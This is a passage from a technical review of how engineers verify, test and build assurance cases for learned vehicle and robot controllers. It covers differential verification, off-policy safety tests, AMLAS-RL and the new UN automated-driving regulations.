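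Das and colleagues explain this by which units have an undetermined sign. If these units differ between checks, a template that covers every check has to leave all of them undetermined, which usually makes it too loose to prove anything. Their automatic method was on average only 1.13 times as fast as the earlier one, and the experiments covered image classifiers rather than closed-loop controllers.

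### Verifying the difference between two networks

Engineers can also prove that the new network's output stays close to the old one's. Bounding each network's output separately gives a loose bound on their difference. If both networks provably command between 3 and 5 m/s² of braking, the separate bounds allow a difference of up to 2 m/s², even when the networks are identical.

*Differential verification*, which *ReluDiff* (2020) introduced, tracks the difference itself through the layers. Let x and x′ be the values entering a layer in the old and new networks, and W and W′ the layer's weights. Then

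W·x − W′·x′ = W·(x − x′) + (W − W′)·x′

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weights. If the networks are identical, the difference is zero at every layer. The ReLU units need further approximations, which *NeuroDiff* (2020) made tighter.

In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) compared their differential verifier with a leading general-purpose verifier. Theirs was typically more than 300 times as fast on pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN. But tracking differences did not help to prove that two classifiers always make the same top choice, which they argue is a basic limitation of the approach. Differential verification therefore offers little for controllers that choose between discrete actions such as left and right.

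For a controller with continuous actions, this kind of proof can directly extend the old safety evidence to the new controller. Suppose the software proves that a retrained braking controller never differs from the validated one by more than 0.1 m/s² for any permitted input. Over the two-second stop in the braking example, that difference uses up at most about 0.2 m of the 1 m margin, so the old proof still holds with about 0.8 m left. Unlike the conformal discrepancy bounds described earlier, this bound covers every permitted input.

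Most of these tools need networks with matching layers. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) extends the approach to pruned networks by putting a dummy unit that outputs zero wherever pruning removed one. It also relaxes the guarantee, requiring the two outputs to agree within a tolerance for only a chosen share of the inputs, such as 99%. This avoids rejecting a good network because of a few odd inputs. But for a controller, the remaining 1% could contain the situations in which a small difference causes a crash.

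The two networks must also receive the same input. Teuber and colleagues list teacher–student training as an application, but it qualifies only if the student receives the teacher's input. Engineers could attach a sensor model to a camera-based student so that both networks start from the state. However, the combined network would have more layers than the teacher and unrelated weights, so the subtraction would cancel little. Sampling the discrepancy is still more practical for the step from teacher to student.

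### Estimating a candidate's cost from the incumbent's runs

When engineers can't prove that a changed controller is safe, they have to test it, but hardware trials expose people to a controller that may be unsafe. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes Dejavu, a method that needs only recorded runs of a safe controller already in use.

It relies on *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to recorded actions that the candidate would choose more often. Suppose the incumbent overtakes slow vehicles in 10% of encounters and the candidate would overtake in 20%. In 1,000 recorded encounters, the incumbent overtakes 100 times and has five near misses, all while overtaking. Each overtaking manoeuvre counts double for the candidate, which gives an estimate of ten near misses per 1,000 encounters without running the candidate.

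In a run with many steps, the weight at step t is the product

w(t) = product over steps 0 to t of (candidate's probability of the recorded action ÷ incumbent's probability of it)

Dejavu multiplies the safety cost at each step by this weight and sums the results, discounting later costs. The average total over many runs equals the candidate's expected cost in the real environment. A candidate counts as safe if this expected cost is below a chosen limit. The test is valid even if the candidate came from a poor simulator, though such candidates tend to need more data to pass.

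Engineers must then decide when they have enough data. With an ordinary statistical test, they will accept too many unsafe candidates if they check the result after every batch and stop as soon as it looks good. Dejavu instead uses a bound that is valid at every sample size, based on an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with one unit and, before each recorded run, bets that the run's weighted cost will be below the limit. If the candidate's true expected cost is above the limit, these bets lose money on average, and the chance that the gambler's capital ever reaches 40 units is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The software can therefore check after every batch and promote the candidate as soon as the capital reaches 40.

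### An error budget for all future updates

Two tests at 2.5% each would use up a total error budget of 5%, and a deployed system may need dozens of updates. The simplest remedy is to give test k a share of 1/(k(k + 1)) of the budget. These shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 1, however many tests are run. With a 5% budget, the first three tests get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the tenth gets 0.045%. The number of runs a test needs grows with the logarithm of the inverse of its error level, so the tenth test needs only about twice as many runs as the first if everything else is equal.

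Dejavu wastes less of the risk budget. When a candidate passes, the level of its test carries over to the next test, because promoting a safe candidate uses up none of the budget. In a long series of promotions, the level settles at about 65% of the budget instead of shrinking towards zero. When a candidate fails, the next test can reuse the recorded runs, provided that nobody used them to train or choose the new candidate. Tangri and Calliess prove that the probability of ever deploying an unsafe controller is at most the budget plus a separate allowance for the chance that the first incumbent was unsafe.

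They tested Dejavu on three simulated benchmarks. In each, the "real" environment was a second simulation in which the motors, the robot's mass or the chance of slipping differed from those in the training simulator. To stop a few runs from dominating the average, they capped the weights at about 2.7.

| Benchmark | Each step costs 1 when the agent is | Limit on discounted cost | Steps in the "real" environment | Average weight left after capping |
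|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity (running robot) | faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | 9.57 million | 0.80 |
| PointGoal (navigation) | in a hazard or by a wall | 8 | 8.65 million | 0.92 |
| IcyLake (4 × 4 grid) | on an icy tile | 1.4 | 0.80 million | 0.98 |

Dejavu stayed within its error budget on all three benchmarks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An earlier off-policy test was also safe but hardly improved on the first controller. Training directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward but often deployed unsafe controllers. SPiDR, the pessimistic training method described earlier, was also safe but earned less reward than Dejavu, and Tangri and Calliess had to tune it for each environment.

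These experiments had an error budget of 10%, including the allowance for the first controller, and 20 training runs per benchmark. Even if none of the 20 runs had deployed an unsafe controller, the true rate of runs that do so could be about 14%. Tangri and Calliess call sample efficiency the method's main limitation. At 20 steps a second, 9.57 million steps take 133 hours, though this covers a whole series of up to 50 tests.

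The proof assumes that no weight reaches the cap. Without capping, the average weight is exactly 1, so the last column of the table shows that the assumption failed on all three benchmarks. Capping can only lower the estimated cost, which makes an unsafe candidate more likely to pass. If the average weight were 0.80 at every step of the running task, the estimate could be too low by as much as 20 under the paper's formula, which is four times the cost limit. The real error is probably much smaller, because capping removes less weight in the early steps, which count most. Still, the evidence that these controllers were safe comes from measuring their costs after promotion, and the test was meant to make that measurement unnecessary.

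### A candidate with different sensors

Tangri and Calliess assume that both controllers choose their actions from the same state. For a candidate that uses sensor readings, *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the weight as the candidate's probability of the recorded action given its history of readings, divided by the incumbent's probability of that action given the state.

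To compute this weight, engineers must log the incumbent's action at every step, the probability it gave that action, and the readings the candidate would have received. If the candidate uses a new camera, they must therefore mount it on the incumbent's vehicle throughout data collection, with the same position and timing it will have after the change. The incumbent's software should store each probability when it acts, because engineers cannot reconstruct it later if the incumbent reacted to a radar signal that nobody recorded. They also need a separate way to measure the safety cost, since a camera that fails to detect a pedestrian will also fail to detect a near miss with that pedestrian.

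These requirements rule out using the method on public roads for the original step from teacher to student, because a teacher that needs the exact state can't drive there. The teacher could be the incumbent in a laboratory where motion-capture cameras measure the state. Outside the laboratory, the method suits a later change, when one sensor-based controller replaces another.

The incumbent must also sometimes take every action the candidate might take. Suppose the candidate has learned to edge forward when a parked van blocks its view. An incumbent with a better view never does this, so reweighting its runs cannot show how dangerous the action is. Hu and Wager (2021) prove in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* that this kind of estimation is strictly harder when the state is hidden. The rate at which more data reduce the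 error depends on how much the two controllers' choices overlap and how quickly the effect of the system's past fades.

Small differences between the controllers compound over long runs. If the candidate is 5% more likely than the incumbent to take each recorded action, the weight after 200 steps is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Such a run is very rare, because most runs contain a mix of ratios above and below 1. If each ratio is equally likely to be 1.05 or 0.95, then by a standard approximation 1,000 recorded runs provide as much information as about 600 runs of the candidate. With ratios of 1.2 and 0.8, it takes about 2,500 recorded runs to match one run of the candidate.

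Dejavu keeps the ratios close to 1 by starting the candidate from the incumbent's weights and penalising differences in behaviour during training. A network for a new camera can't start from those weights if its inputs differ. Engineers could first distil the incumbent into the new network, but the new readings would still lead to somewhat different actions at almost every step.

The problem is worse for deterministic controllers. A student trained on squared error outputs one exact braking command for each reading, and that command will almost never equal the recorded one. The weight is then zero in almost every run, so the estimated cost is zero too, however dangerous the candidate is.

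Engineers can add random noise to both controllers' commands, but the noise then acts on the real brakes, and the test applies only to the noisy version of the candidate. The noise also has to be large compared with the difference between the controllers. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s² and the candidate always brakes 0.04 m/s² harder than the incumbent, engineers need about 3,000 recorded runs of the incumbent to get as much information as one run of the candidate would give.

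A limit on average cost is also a much weaker guarantee than a reachable set provides. If each collision has a cost of 100 and the limit is 1, a candidate that collides in one run out of 200 has an average cost of 0.5 and counts as safe. Engineers can instead assign each collision a cost of 1 and set the limit at 0.001. With weights capped at 2.7 and a test level of 2.5%, Dejavu would then need at least 20,000 recorded runs, even if none contained a collision. Directly testing the candidate would support the same claim after about 3,700 collision-free runs, but those runs would expose people to the candidate.

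The guarantee also assumes independent runs under fixed conditions, but Tangri and Calliess note that many deployed systems run without resets and change over time.

### Gradual release under supervision

If the controllers are deterministic or differ too much for reweighting, the remaining option is to release the candidate gradually. It can first run on the vehicle's computer without controlling the vehicle, while engineers compare its commands with the incumbent's. This is safe and reveals large disagreements, but it does not show what would happen if the candidate were in control. The candidate then drives a few vehicles at low speed in a restricted area, with a supervisor who can take over. Engineers add vehicles, raise the speed and expand the area as failure-free hours accumulate, and return to the incumbent if something goes wrong.

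A supervisor offers only limited protection. In the braking example, the controller should brake 11 m from the obstacle. If it doesn't, and the supervisor takes one second to react, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s will be 1 m from the obstacle but need 10 m to stop. The supervisor can prevent the crash only if the vehicle is set to brake from at least 20 m away or moves no faster than about 6.6 m/s. Either change makes the behaviour tested under supervision different from that of the final release. The record will also overstate the controller's safety unless engineers count every intervention that prevented a crash as a failure.

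The main drawback of testing on the road is that it exposes real people to an unproven controller. Ten vehicles that each drive ten hours a day accumulate 3,000 hours in a month. If there are no failures in that time, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one per 1,000 hours. If the true rate is one per 1,000 hours, there will be about three failures on average during that month. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below about one per 10,000 hours would take ten months without a failure. Irfan and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock, who concluded that demonstrating the reliability of automated vehicles by road driving alone would be unaffordable.

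Each update also restarts the count, unless engineers can show that the earlier hours still apply. If this fleet receives a new controller every month, no version will spend enough hours on the road to show that its failure rate is much below one per 1,000 hours.

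## Writing the assurance case and reopening it after a change

A team that replaces its controller every month cannot gather all its evidence again each time. To reuse earlier evidence, the team must know which claim each result supports and under what conditions. Engineers record this in the *assurance case*, the structured safety argument that regulators usually call a safety case.

The case starts from a claim about the whole system, for example that a vehicle stops before it hits a stationary obstacle. Engineers divide this claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a proof, a test report or a set of measurements. The *argument* is the reasoning for why the top claim follows if the narrower ones are true. It rests on *assumptions*, such as a level road, which the team states but does not prove. Many teams draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation,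 which has a different shape for each kind of element.

A careful case also records *defeaters*, doubts that would defeat a claim if justified. Suppose a test on 10,000 images is the evidence that a camera network never overestimates a distance by more than 0.5 m. One image with an overestimate of 2 m would refute the claim. If all the images came from one sunny afternoon, the claim might still be true, but the test would not support it for rain. If the reference distances came from a badly calibrated lidar, the test would not support the claim under any conditions. Engineers write down how they investigated each doubt and keep the unresolved ones in the case for reviewers to see.

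### AMLAS and its adaptation to reinforcement learning

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published in 2021, is a method for building the part of an assurance case that concerns a learned component. At each of its six stages, engineers collect evidence and fill in a standard argument pattern.

The method was designed for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt it to controllers that learn by trial and error and call the result AMLAS-RL. Their running example is a simulated delivery vehicle that takes 48 range readings as input and must reach a goal, spend little time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle.

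In the first stage, engineers describe the component and its operating conditions and decide which safety requirements it must meet. The delivery vehicle has to reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. In the second stage, they turn these into requirements on the network. For an object detector, one could be a limit on missed pedestrians. A controller's individual actions are rarely safe or unsafe in themselves, so its requirements concern whole sequences of actions and are largely the same as the system's.

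The third stage covers data, which must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In reinforcement learning the controller generates its own data, so Imrie and colleagues apply these criteria to the simulator. The simulator must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating conditions and supply inputs like those of the deployed sensors. Training must also revisit important situations often enough. The stage produces three plans instead of datasets: one for training, one for the developers' tests, and one for verification, which a separate team writes and keeps from the developers.

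Developers train and test the network in the fourth stage, and a separate team verifies it in the fifth. In the sixth, engineers install it in the full system, run operational scenarios and log its errors. AMLAS-RL requires this log to record the sequence of states around each error, because the decision that caused a crash may have come many steps earlier.

The vehicle did not get that far:

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests | Verifiers' random tests | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
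|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The verifiers ran targeted tests that started the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle, and found a weakness that averaging over random tests had hidden. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommend going back to the third stage.

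The random tests are also weaker evidence than they appear. A success rate of 60.8% in 500 trials is consistent with a true rate as low as about 56%. If the observed rate stayed at 60.8%, it would take around 10,000 trials to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 60%. The time limit applies to each mission, but the results include only an average, and many missions could exceed 20 steps even with an average of 15.5.

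The formal requirements also contain a mistake. The model-checking formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the first formula, as printed, requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the software used the right codes, but a reviewer should still compare every formula with the sentence it is meant to express before relying on a proof.

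A distilled controller needs both versions of the method, because the teacher usually learns by reinforcement and the student learns from the teacher's labels. The data criteria are useful here, but they can miss cases where the teacher has information the student lacks. If a parked van hides a cyclist, the teacher's label is accurate for the true state and passes a check against ground truth, but it is a bad label for a student whose camera shows only the van. Engineers would have to add a check that the student's sensor readings contain enough information to justify the labelled action.

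Imrie and colleagues treat their simulator as a perfect copy of the vehicle's world. In future work, they plan to use a wheeled robot to study what evidence a team needs when it trains a controller in simulation and then deploys it on a physical robot.

### An assurance case for the braking vehicle

The braking vehicle with the corrected rule, which applies full braking when the estimated distance falls to 12.5 m, is simple enough for a complete outline. Suppose it works on a private site with level, dry roads, in daylight, at up to 10 m/s, and all obstacles are stationary. The top claim could then be:

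*In these conditions, the vehicle with this camera, this network and these brakes hits an obstacle in at most one approach in 1,000.*

The claim is about the installed network, so simulated runs of a state-based controller cannot support it directly. The figure is only an illustration, and a site where people walk would need a much lower one.

The *design claim* covers the state-based rule. If full braking begins at a true distance of at least 11 m and the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s², the vehicle stops with at least 1 m to spare. A reachability proof and the hand calculation both support this. The assumption most likely to fail is that the road is level. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces the deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², and the vehicle needs 11.1 m to stop.

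The *sensing claim*, which covers the step from exact state to sensors, is that full braking begins at a true distance of at least 11 m in at least 99.95% of approaches. If the network outputs a distance, engineers can support the claim by measuring the error in that distance and the delay. If the network maps images straight to a braking command, they can bound the difference between its braking point and that of the state-based rule, or verify the network with a sensor model. The weakest assumption is that the test approaches include every kind of obstacle on the site. Increasing the distance margin will not help if the network fails to detect an obstacle, such as a low pallet.

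The *vehicle claim*, which covers the step from simulator to hardware, is that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² of deceleration in at least 99.95% of stops. Engineers can support it with brake tests, measurements of the simulation gap and runs of the real vehicle toward a foam obstacle. If the sensing evidence comes from simulated images, this claim must also cover the difference between those images and the real camera's. The most likely cause of failure is wear, since brakes that pass in spring may be weaker by winter.

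The *monitoring claim* is that the vehicle slows down or stops when it leaves its operating conditions, and that the operator learns of failing assumptions in time to act. Engineers can test whether the vehicle slows or stops by covering the lens, wetting the road or reducing the brake pressure. The assumption most likely to be false is that the monitor fails independently of the controller, because a monitor that uses the same camera will probably miss the same pallet. Stopping is a safe response for this vehicle, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and vehicles, points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

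The claims also have to fit together. The same survey warns that components verified individually can form an unsafe system if their assumptions conflict. Here, the design claim holds only if braking begins by 11 m, and the sensing claim is that it will. If engineers had measured the delay on a fast workstation instead of the vehicle's own computer, the two claims would not fit together, and neither team's report would show it.

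A collision requires either late braking or weak brakes, so its probability is at most the sum of their probabilities, 0.05% + 0.05% = 0.1%. This holds whether or not the two problems tend to occur together. This figure is not reduced to account for monitoring.

If engineers count only passes and failures, each claim needs about 7,400 trials without a failure to reach 97.5% confidence, which gives 95% confidence in both at once. Testing the whole vehicle directly would support the top claim after about 3,000 approaches without a collision, so dividing the claim requires more trials at first. But it lets the team test the brakes without an obstacle and the network on recorded images, and keep the brake results when the network changes.

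Measuring a quantity also takes far fewer trials than counting passes. If the deceleration in 50 stops averages 6 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.1, a stop at 5 m/s² would be ten standard deviations below the average. This comparison is only useful if rare stops resemble common ones, and a stop on spilled oil would not. Once the system is in use, the team can record the clearance at the end of every emergency stop, which should be 1 to 2 m under the corrected rule. A stop that leaves 0.4 m avoids a collision but shows that some assumption has failed.

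### Confidence figures that share a simulator

Multiplying the percentages in an assurance case does not give an overall confidence, partly because they often measure different things. For example, a conformal bound may hold for the next approach with 95% probability, while 95% confidence in a brake test describes how often such tests give a correct limit. The product, about 90%, is neither a failure rate nor a confidence level for one.

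Even with comparable figures, the combined error probability depends on how the claims are connected. If two claims must both hold and each has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%, whether or not the claims are independent. Assuming independence and multiplying the probabilities that each claim holds lowers this bound only to 9.75%, so adding the error probabilities gives nearly the same bound without that assumption.

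Multiplication can be badly misleading when two results support the *same* claim. Suppose engineers check a student with random tests and with a directed search for crashes, and each method has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe controller. If the two methods fail independently, an unsafe controller passes both with probability 0.25%. But both methods use one simulator. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this simulator leaves out whatever makes the controller unsafe, such as glare from low sun. In that case both methods are certain to pass it, and the overall probability is

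0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05² = 10.2%

which is about 40 times higher. Further tests in the same simulator can never bring it below 10%. Real approaches in low sun could do so, even in modest numbers if the glare causes frequent failures.

When several pieces of evidence share a source, one defeater can invalidate all of them. For example, if engineers train a sensor model and calibrate an error bound on the same recordings, and those recordings contain no wet roads, both results will look better than they should. Applying a second statistical method to the same recordings would add no evidence about wet roads. The assurance case should therefore list the simulator, recordings, reference instruments and software behind each piece of evidence.

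The 10% in the example is a judgement, and engineers can rarely measure such a number. To report their results honestly, they may have to present the statistical results as conditional on the simulator being credible and give the evidence for the simulator separately, without combining the two.

### What each change reopens

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against assuming that evidence for one configuration is still valid after a material change. Some of that evidence may still be valid. The table covers the braking vehicle's four claims under five common changes.

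| Change | Claims it reopens | Least evidence needed to close them |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, same architecture | Sensing; monitoring, if the monitor uses the network's outputs | New error or discrepancy measurements on recordings that nobody used for retraining, then driving tests. A proof that the new commands stay close enough to the old ones can replace the measurements for the inputs it covers |
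| New architecture | Sensing; monitoring | As for new weights, plus new delay measurements on the onboard computer and new calibration of any error bound |
| New sensor | Sensing; monitoring; vehicle, where it relies on simulated images | Labelled recordings from the sensor in its final position, in all permitted light and weather; new delay measurements; a new sensor model if the case uses one; driving tests |
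| New simulator | Every claim that will rely on its results, and every claim that relied on the old simulator if the new one exposes an error there | Paired real and simulated runs, and a repeat of some earlier tests with an explanation of any differences |
| Wider operating conditions | All four | A new stopping calculation, recordings and real trials from the added conditions, counted separately, and tests of the monitor at the new limits |

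A new architecture can invalidate the sensing claim even if its distance estimates are just as accurate. Suppose the new network runs more slowly and raises the total delay from 0.1 s to 0.2 s. In the worst case, the estimate falls to 12.5 m when the true distance is 12 m. The vehicle then covers 2 m before it brakes and needs another 10 m to stop, so it touches the obstacle. A team that compared only the two networks' accuracy would not notice the problem.

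Old recordings are unusually useful in this example because the controller only decides when to brake. Until then the vehicle approaches at a constant speed, so the camera would have recorded the same images with any network installed. A controller that also steers changes what the camera records next, so it needs driving tests or a simulator as well. Recordings become less useful each time the team uses them to choose between networks.

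A new simulator does not change the vehicle, so old results remain as good as they were. The danger is that the 7,400 approaches may come to include runs from both simulators without anyone noticing, and without evidence that the two agree.

The size of a change in operating conditions is a poor guide to its consequences. Raising the speed limit from 10 to 11 m/s increases the stopping distance from 10 m to 12.1 m. That increase is more than the vehicle's whole margin, and the delay adds another 10 cm. The vehicle would also have to brake from further away, where the camera's error may be larger than in any of the earlier tests.

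### Rules for road vehicles and aircraft

Regulators now expect assurance cases for automated driving. In June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle standards, adopted two related texts. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains how they differ. UN Regulation No. 185 is binding in places where authorities approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that the United States, China, Canada and others can write into national law. Both apply to systems that perform the entire driving task within stated operating conditions, including systems that may ask a human to take over.

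Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) issued a formal notice on 30 July that gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a shorter wait of roughly one month.

Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They must also run an audited safety management system. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the required safety case as claims, arguments and evidence, which an approval authority or designated assessor reviews. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) notes that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety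 case and reports from the road than on strict tests with pass marks.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's paragraphs on test evidence. The manufacturer must explain how it chose its scenarios and give the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to judge coverage of the operating conditions. Assessors judge simulated, track and real-world tests together for coverage, consistency and relevance. Because real-world testing is one of the three required sources, Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence. But a mileage total with no link to the operating conditions would clearly fall short. A teacher's simulated runs would probably fall short too, because the teacher is not the controller in the car.

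**Virtual tests.** Manufacturers have to show that their simulators are credible before they can use the results. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that the draft even covered the qualifications of individual staff who work on simulation tools. Authorities may also run confirmatory tests. Under the European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), an assessor may derive these tests from the claims in the safety case and run them virtually, within the scope and capability of the tools. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, the confirmatory tests share all of that simulator's flaws, as the two test methods did in the low-sun example.

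Once vehicles are on the road, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. According to Sandhu and colleagues, reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, unauthorised modifications and driving outside the operating conditions. These reports could supply much of the evidence for a monitoring claim. An emergency stop that ends 0.4 m from an obstacle would be especially informative if the manufacturer compared that distance with the predicted clearance.

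The rules are written for software that does not change its driving behaviour by learning in the vehicle. Changes therefore arrive as updates, and manufacturers must maintain a process for them. The Alliance complained that the draft was unclear about changes to operating conditions after certification, and asked that incremental changes not require full recertification. That request is reasonable if "incremental" means that few claims reopen. For the braking vehicle, 1 m/s of extra speed would reopen too many claims to count as incremental.

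Work on a second phase has already begun. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, that include an emergency recovery plan for failures affecting a whole fleet. Such a plan matters for learned controllers because every vehicle with the same weights has the same weaknesses.

Manufacturers can also use ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from 2024 on AI safety in road vehicles. It gives guidance on requirements, data, testing and monitoring for AI components, and on the assurance argument that connects them.

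Aviation is at an earlier stage. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal for rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general provisions to particular areas of aviation. Distillation is a form of supervised learning, so a student might fall within the first proposal while its teacher, if trained by reinforcement learning, falls outside it. An applicant would then need a case for the student that does not depend on the teacher's validation.

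### Cases written to confirm a decision

Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long criticised safety cases for inviting this confirmation bias and argues that analysts should look for ways the system could be unsafe.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. One caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, a year after contractors and officials had completed the aircraft's safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

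Distillation also tempts teams to base the case on the teacher's record, which is often excellent and already on file. In Messikommer and colleagues' quadrotor work, the students failed far more often than their teachers, so even a thorough, well-organised case built on the teacher's flights could have been wrong. The risk is greater when a team writes the case after the controller is finished. Imrie and colleagues mention a 2024 safety case for a small Quanser car that applied three of the AMLAS stages to an existing controller. They designed AMLAS-RL for use during development instead.

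Carmakers object for different reasons. The Alliance supports safety cases in principle and supported adopting the global regulation. But it argued that the documentation goes well beyond what is needed to demonstrate safety, and that it could take up engineers' time, freeze specifications and slow down improvements. It also argued that regulating a company's processes does not set a minimum level of safety, and that no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity to assess cases in the depth envisaged in the draft.

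The point about capacity is serious, even though the industry has an obvious interest in lighter rules. An assessor who cannot rerun the simulations or question the statistics can check only whether the documents are complete. The Alliance also asked for protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions in lawsuits. Without that protection, engineers have a reason to leave their doubts out of the assurance case, where a reviewer most needs them.

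One response is to assign someone to try to make the case fail. In AMLAS-RL, a separate team writes tests that the developers cannot prepare for, and in the worked example those tests stopped the vehicle. However, Imrie and colleagues devised both teams' plans, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't show that it works in a company with a launch date. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the robotaxi company Waymo, proposes assessing how well the evidence supports each claim. This should make a weak claim harder to overlook when the case as a whole seems strong.

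Fixed tests with pass marks would be easier to enforce, but developers could train a network until it passed the published scenarios, and passing would then reveal little about how it behaves in other situations. Reports from the road are harder to train for. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, calls operational experience the true test of these systems. But this evidence accumulates slowly for rare accidents.

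A team can also decide before testing which results would make it withdraw a claim. For the braking vehicle, the team could commit to reopening the case after any emergency stop that ends less than 1 m from an obstacle. The commitment is useful only if someone measures the clearance after every emergency stop and has the authority to take the vehicles out of service.
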